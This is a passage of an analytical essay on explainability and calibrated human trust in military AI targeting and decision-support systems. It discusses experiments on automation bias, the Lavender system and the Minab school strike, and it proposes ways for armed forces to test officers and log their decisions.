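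Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that many real missions cross domains or fall into ambiguous phases of conflict, and that the line between offence and defence is often unclear. They propose combining all the contexts that apply. This makes a group less likely to overlook a requirement, but it does not help when requirements conflict. The workload is also considerable, since NATO has six principles and a full set of guidelines would need 450 interpretations (75 × 6) before anyone combined contexts.

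The framework is more convincing as a checklist for buyers. A ministry could ask a supplier which of the 75 contexts its product is meant for and what each kind of user will see in each one. A supplier that offered the same explanation screen in every context would have to justify that choice.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, also treats context as central. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), calls for "informed human decisions and context-specific approaches" in the design, testing and deployment of military AI. The commission asks developers and armed forces to build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, adds that the report proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making. Such limits would apply in all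 75 contexts, so context cannot settle every question. Meerveld and Lindelauf partly allow for this, since they hold that human rights and the norms of just war are relevant in every case and only their application varies.

Lindelauf was a member of the commission's expert advisory group but not a commissioner. The experts' policy notes informed parts of the report, but the chair and commissioners are solely responsible for its views, so the report cannot be read as a statement of his position.

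### A dog and its handler

Wood doubts that explanations are much help to the soldiers who use a system, whatever the context. Some autonomous weapons operate without any human supervision, so nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the system's decisions, and would be either too long to use or incomplete.

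When a person does supervise the system, an explanation can mislead them. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier examined a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another showed the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar, but a user who saw only the first might have found it convincing. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but a soldier in combat may have no time to read it.

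Wood also fears that explainability will become a formality. An armed force might assume that anyone can operate an explainable system, and neglect the long joint training that makes a person good at predicting it. Wood prefers the model of a dog and its handler. He can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs the ground, and knows which one means Buddy has found food. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better but would predict Buddy's behavior less well. Wood argues that a soldier can likewise predict a system without knowing the reasons for its behavior.

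Wood's example of failure is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not to opacity in the system. But a poor interface can keep a crew from learning what a system's output is based on, which is a failure of explainability in the broad sense.

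Wood still thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design systems and find faults in them. This division between engineers and operators leaves out the lawyer in the swarm example, who is neither. Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* examines how well the law of war fits systems that even their designers do not understand. A lawyer who has to judge whether a commander had good reason to attack needs to know what the system's label was based on, and a handler's feeling that the system is usually right is a poor substitute.

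Lindelauf's texts also support a reply about users. Wood writes mostly about weapons in combat, but Lindelauf writes mainly about planning and intelligence, where the objection about time is much weaker because a staff may have hours to compare options. A handler's skill comes from past experience, so it may fail in the abrupt changes that Lindelauf and Meerveld warn of in their article on black boxes. A crew that had flown fifty good routes with the planning program would have no reason to distrust its rating of 6 for the route under the hidden radar. Buddy sniffs differently when he has found food, but a 6 looks the same whether it is based on fifty nearby ratings or none, so the crew would need to see the ratings behind it. Software updates also make familiarity with a program less reliable.

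Wood and Lindelauf still agree on much. Wood concludes that the value of an explanation depends on the context and on who receives it, and the MARC policy note cites an article he co-wrote on guidelines for different users. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues later cited the work on MARC as research into how context affects deployment, and added that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible.

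Misleading explanations, which Wood warns about, remain a problem for the MARC procedure. An operator in the dialogue may ask for a heat map because it looks helpful, and the group may record it as a requirement. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not ask the group to test whether seeing the map helps operators tell when the system is wrong.

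## Checking whether commanders trust a system too much or too little

Lindelauf's texts give little guidance on how to run such a test. The 2023 paper stresses human biases, and the 2025 policy note on context mentions trust in automation, operators' workload and loss of skill. But Lindelauf and Meerveld do not develop these remarks into a theory of calibrated trust or automation bias. The methods and evidence come mostly from other researchers.

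### Counting right decisions

Suppose an AI gives a commander 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Each is a choice between two options, one right and one wrong, so a commander who rejects a recommendation makes the right decision only when the AI is wrong. The invented figures below show what might happen without an explanation and with two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
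|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| Only persuades | 79 | 19 | 98 | 80 |
| Exposes errors | 76 | 8 | 84 | 88 |

The number of correct decisions is the machine's 80, plus the wrong recommendations the commander rejects, minus the right ones the commander rejects. Without an explanation, this comes to 80 + 5 − 5, so the commander does no better than the machine alone. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 90 to 98 but still yields 80 correct decisions (80 + 1 − 1). The explanation that exposes errors yields 88 (80 + 12 − 4), even though the commander accepts fewer recommendations than with no explanation. A supplier who advertised higher acceptance would therefore be promoting the product that leads to fewer correct decisions.

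The total also doesn't show which errors the commander makes. If each recommendation is to attack a building, the persuasive explanation raises the number of wrongful attacks from 15 to 19 and lowers the number of legitimate targets spared from 5 to 1. Few armed forces would consider these two errors equally serious, so a test should count them separately.

A fair test must also measure how well the commander scores without the system. If that score is 85, a system that lowers it to 80 does harm, however well calibrated the commander's trust is. With more than two options, rejecting bad advice doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a planner who rightly rejects one landing site may still pick another bad one.

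### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, the largest of the recent military work. They measured something close to acceptance. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions.

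In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes the results of the study he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, and the gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume such bias without evidence. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

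The explanations seem to have been quite simple. A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes them as three pieces of source data behind each strike recommendation. That kind of explanation is closer to a list of the radar tracks behind a threat score than to an account of how a neural network works, and a ministry could easily ask a supplier for it.

Still, a rise in approved strikes doesn't show that decisions improved. In the 100-recommendation example, both explanations could have removed a reluctance to use the machine, but only one improved the decisions. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, though an officer can evaluate a recommendation thoughtfully and still approve the wrong target.

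If soldiers approve a machine's proposals less often than people's, that is good evidence that they do not defer to a machine just because it is a machine. But the comparison also cannot rule out that they accept too many of the machine's errors. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 strikes proposed by a machine and 98 of 100 proposed by human analysts, when only 80 are right in each case. The officers trust the machine less than they trust the analysts, but they still trust both too much.

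*From transparency to trust* (2026), from a doctoral project at Tilburg University, proposes an experiment on explanations for object detection in defence. It would test whether the explanations support justified trust or cause overreliance when the system's reliability changes. Testing these changes matters because an explanation that helps a crew in summer may mislead them when it snows.

### Cadets and aircraft

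To count errors, researchers need a task with known answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from a 2022 survey of nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

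Each round went as follows:

1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and identified it.
2. An adviser, which was either an AI or a human analyst, offered an identification. The researchers described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and they decided at random whether its advice was right.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

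In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood. Everyone did five easier rounds and five harder ones. Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias.

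That conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice, would have had about 524 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The reported count is 516, so the filter appears to have removed almost none. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

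Their figures also give a rough idea of whether the advice improved decisions. If it was right half the time, cadets got right advice in about 258 rounds. They kept their answer in 229 of those, so they corrected a mistake in about 29. In 20 other rounds they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, for a net gain of about nine rounds in 516. The public corrected about 78 mistakes and made 143 new ones, a net loss of about 65. An adviser that is wrong half the time is much worse than anything a force should buy, so these totals show how well people resist bad advice but are weak evidence of how much good advice would help them.

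Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as for one described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the description were true. But in the experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than a track record. A supplier's brochure might affect an officer in the same way.

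The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, came from one country and took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this gap in skill, but it can't adjust for every difference between a cadet and a student in Japan or Sweden.

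A third experiment, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, used realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force instead of a survey. Its results suggest that people may give no weight to the data an AI supplies. This would be easy to miss in a log that recorded only the commander's decisions, because a commander who ignores the AI will still agree with it much of the time.

### What the experiments leave out

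Experiments cannot reproduce the fear of dying or the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. The cadets also had no superior demanding more targets, and they had not already made a hundred decisions that day. Participants know that researchers are watching, so they may be more careful than they would be at work.

Ten rounds are also too few for complacency to develop. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

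The West Point study measured only errors in which people follow wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the swarm example, an ambulance driver would make such an error by taking a street because no drone had marked a bomb there, although no drone had looked.

Even real accidents are hard to classify as cases of too much or too little trust. Wood attributes the shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes partly to overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite the same disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, because the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. Perhaps the crew trusted the system in general but disbelieved its identification of the aircraft.

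### Twenty seconds

Tine Molendijk, who studies military ethics at Radboud University and the Netherlands Defence Academy, describes conditions very unlike those in the experiments. In Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work*, she says Israeli forces were under enormous pressure to produce targets after 7 October 2023. Israel used a system called Lavender to list suspected Hamas militants. Molendijk says military personnel reported that they sometimes had only twenty seconds to check whether a target was the right one. She concludes that humans have no meaningful control in such a case.

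Kahn and colleagues dispute this account, relying on a 2024 Washington Post article. They write that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the problem lay less with hurried operators than with the rules their superiors set. Both explanations could be true, because a commander who accepts a lower level of confidence also creates more targets to check.

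The time a check needs depends on what the person has to look up. The cadets did fairly well with less than twenty seconds for their first look, but they only had to compare three shapes with a guide. An analyst checking a suspected militant may need to find out whether the phone still belongs to the same man and who else is in the house, and nobody can do that in twenty seconds.

The time available for each check also depends on how many people share the work. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by another reader of Schneier's blog, mentions reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Checking 37,000 targets would take one person about 206 hours at twenty seconds each, or more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An army that buys the software without adding reviewers is in effect choosing to spend less time on each target.

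Even if commanders check each recommendation as well as before, they will approve more wrongful attacks when they receive more recommendations. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts finding a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system producing fifty a day. If a commander wrongly accepted 15 in every 100 recommendations, as in the example without an explanation, the number of wrongful attacks would rise from 15 a year to more than 2,700. Shereshevsky worries instead that even correct targeting at this pace would remove a restraint on war, since armies have often spared lawful targets simply because they could not attack them all.

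### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States. The US government had not formally accepted blame by July, when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October. Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes largely from unnamed officials.

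The reports mostly agree that the target data were out of date, but they differ on the part AI played. In March the Washington Post (2026) confirmed with two sources that a preliminary inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blame analysts who overlooked public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Much of their account describes how the US military normally selects targets, not what its staff did in this case.

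The charge of overreliance comes from a later Bloomberg investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System then recommended the school as one of the sites for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

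CNN's sources described almost the opposite mistake. Three of them said that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed an analyst's note about the school because its systems were not connected.

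These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have left an old label in a database, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and hurried staff may have believed the recommendation and dismissed the warnings. The staff would then have relied too much on one output of their software and too little on another. But the reports do not establish that automation bias caused the strike. To establish that, investigators would have to show that the same staff would have rejected the site if people had proposed it from the same record. A list drawn up by hand might have contained the same error.

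An explanation might not have helped either. A screen that gave "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the reason for the recommendation would have matched the data, but the data was wrong about the building. The date someone last checked the record would have been more useful.

### What to test and log

Before a force adopts a system, it can test the officers who will use it on cases with known answers. The officers should decide some cases alone, some with the system's recommendations and some with recommendations and explanations, so that the force can compare how often they are right. The test needs many wrong recommendations, including some based on old records of buildings whose use has changed. If the officers accept eight of 20 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 19 and 61 per cent. If they accept 80 of 200, the range narrows to between 33 and 47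 per cent.

The test should also vary how much time officers have. If they catch most errors in five minutes but few in twenty seconds, the force can estimate how many reviewers it needs or how many targets it must leave alone. The testers can also make the system less reliable halfway through, without announcing it, to see whether trust falls, and withhold some alerts to see whether officers miss what the system doesn't flag. Kahn and colleagues report that the best remedies for automation bias make users check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A force should therefore test the explanation screen as carefully as the detector.

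Once the system is in use, the force needs a record of each decision that includes:

- the officer's own judgment before the recommendation appeared, where time allows
- the recommendation, the software version and the explanation on the screen
- the source and age of the data, and any warnings about them
- the decision, the time it took, and the reason for overriding a warning
- what investigators later learned about the target, preferably from data that the system did not use.

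Some forces lack even a record of which strikes used AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had relied on AI. Without that record, a force cannot calculate how often its officers accept a wrong recommendation.

Rejected recommendations are harder to follow up, because when an officer decides not to attack a building, usually nobody finds out what was in it. If the force investigates only the strikes it carries out, it will learn about officers trusting the system too much (automation bias) but not about them trusting it too little (algorithm aversion). A separate team could review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, with enough time and without seeing what the officer decided. Including test cases with known answers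 in exercises would show whether officers grow less careful over the months.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated check might well have found the school, because it appeared in public sources. But reviewers who know a program has already checked a record may look at it less carefully, so the command would need to measure how many outdated records the staff and the program catch together.
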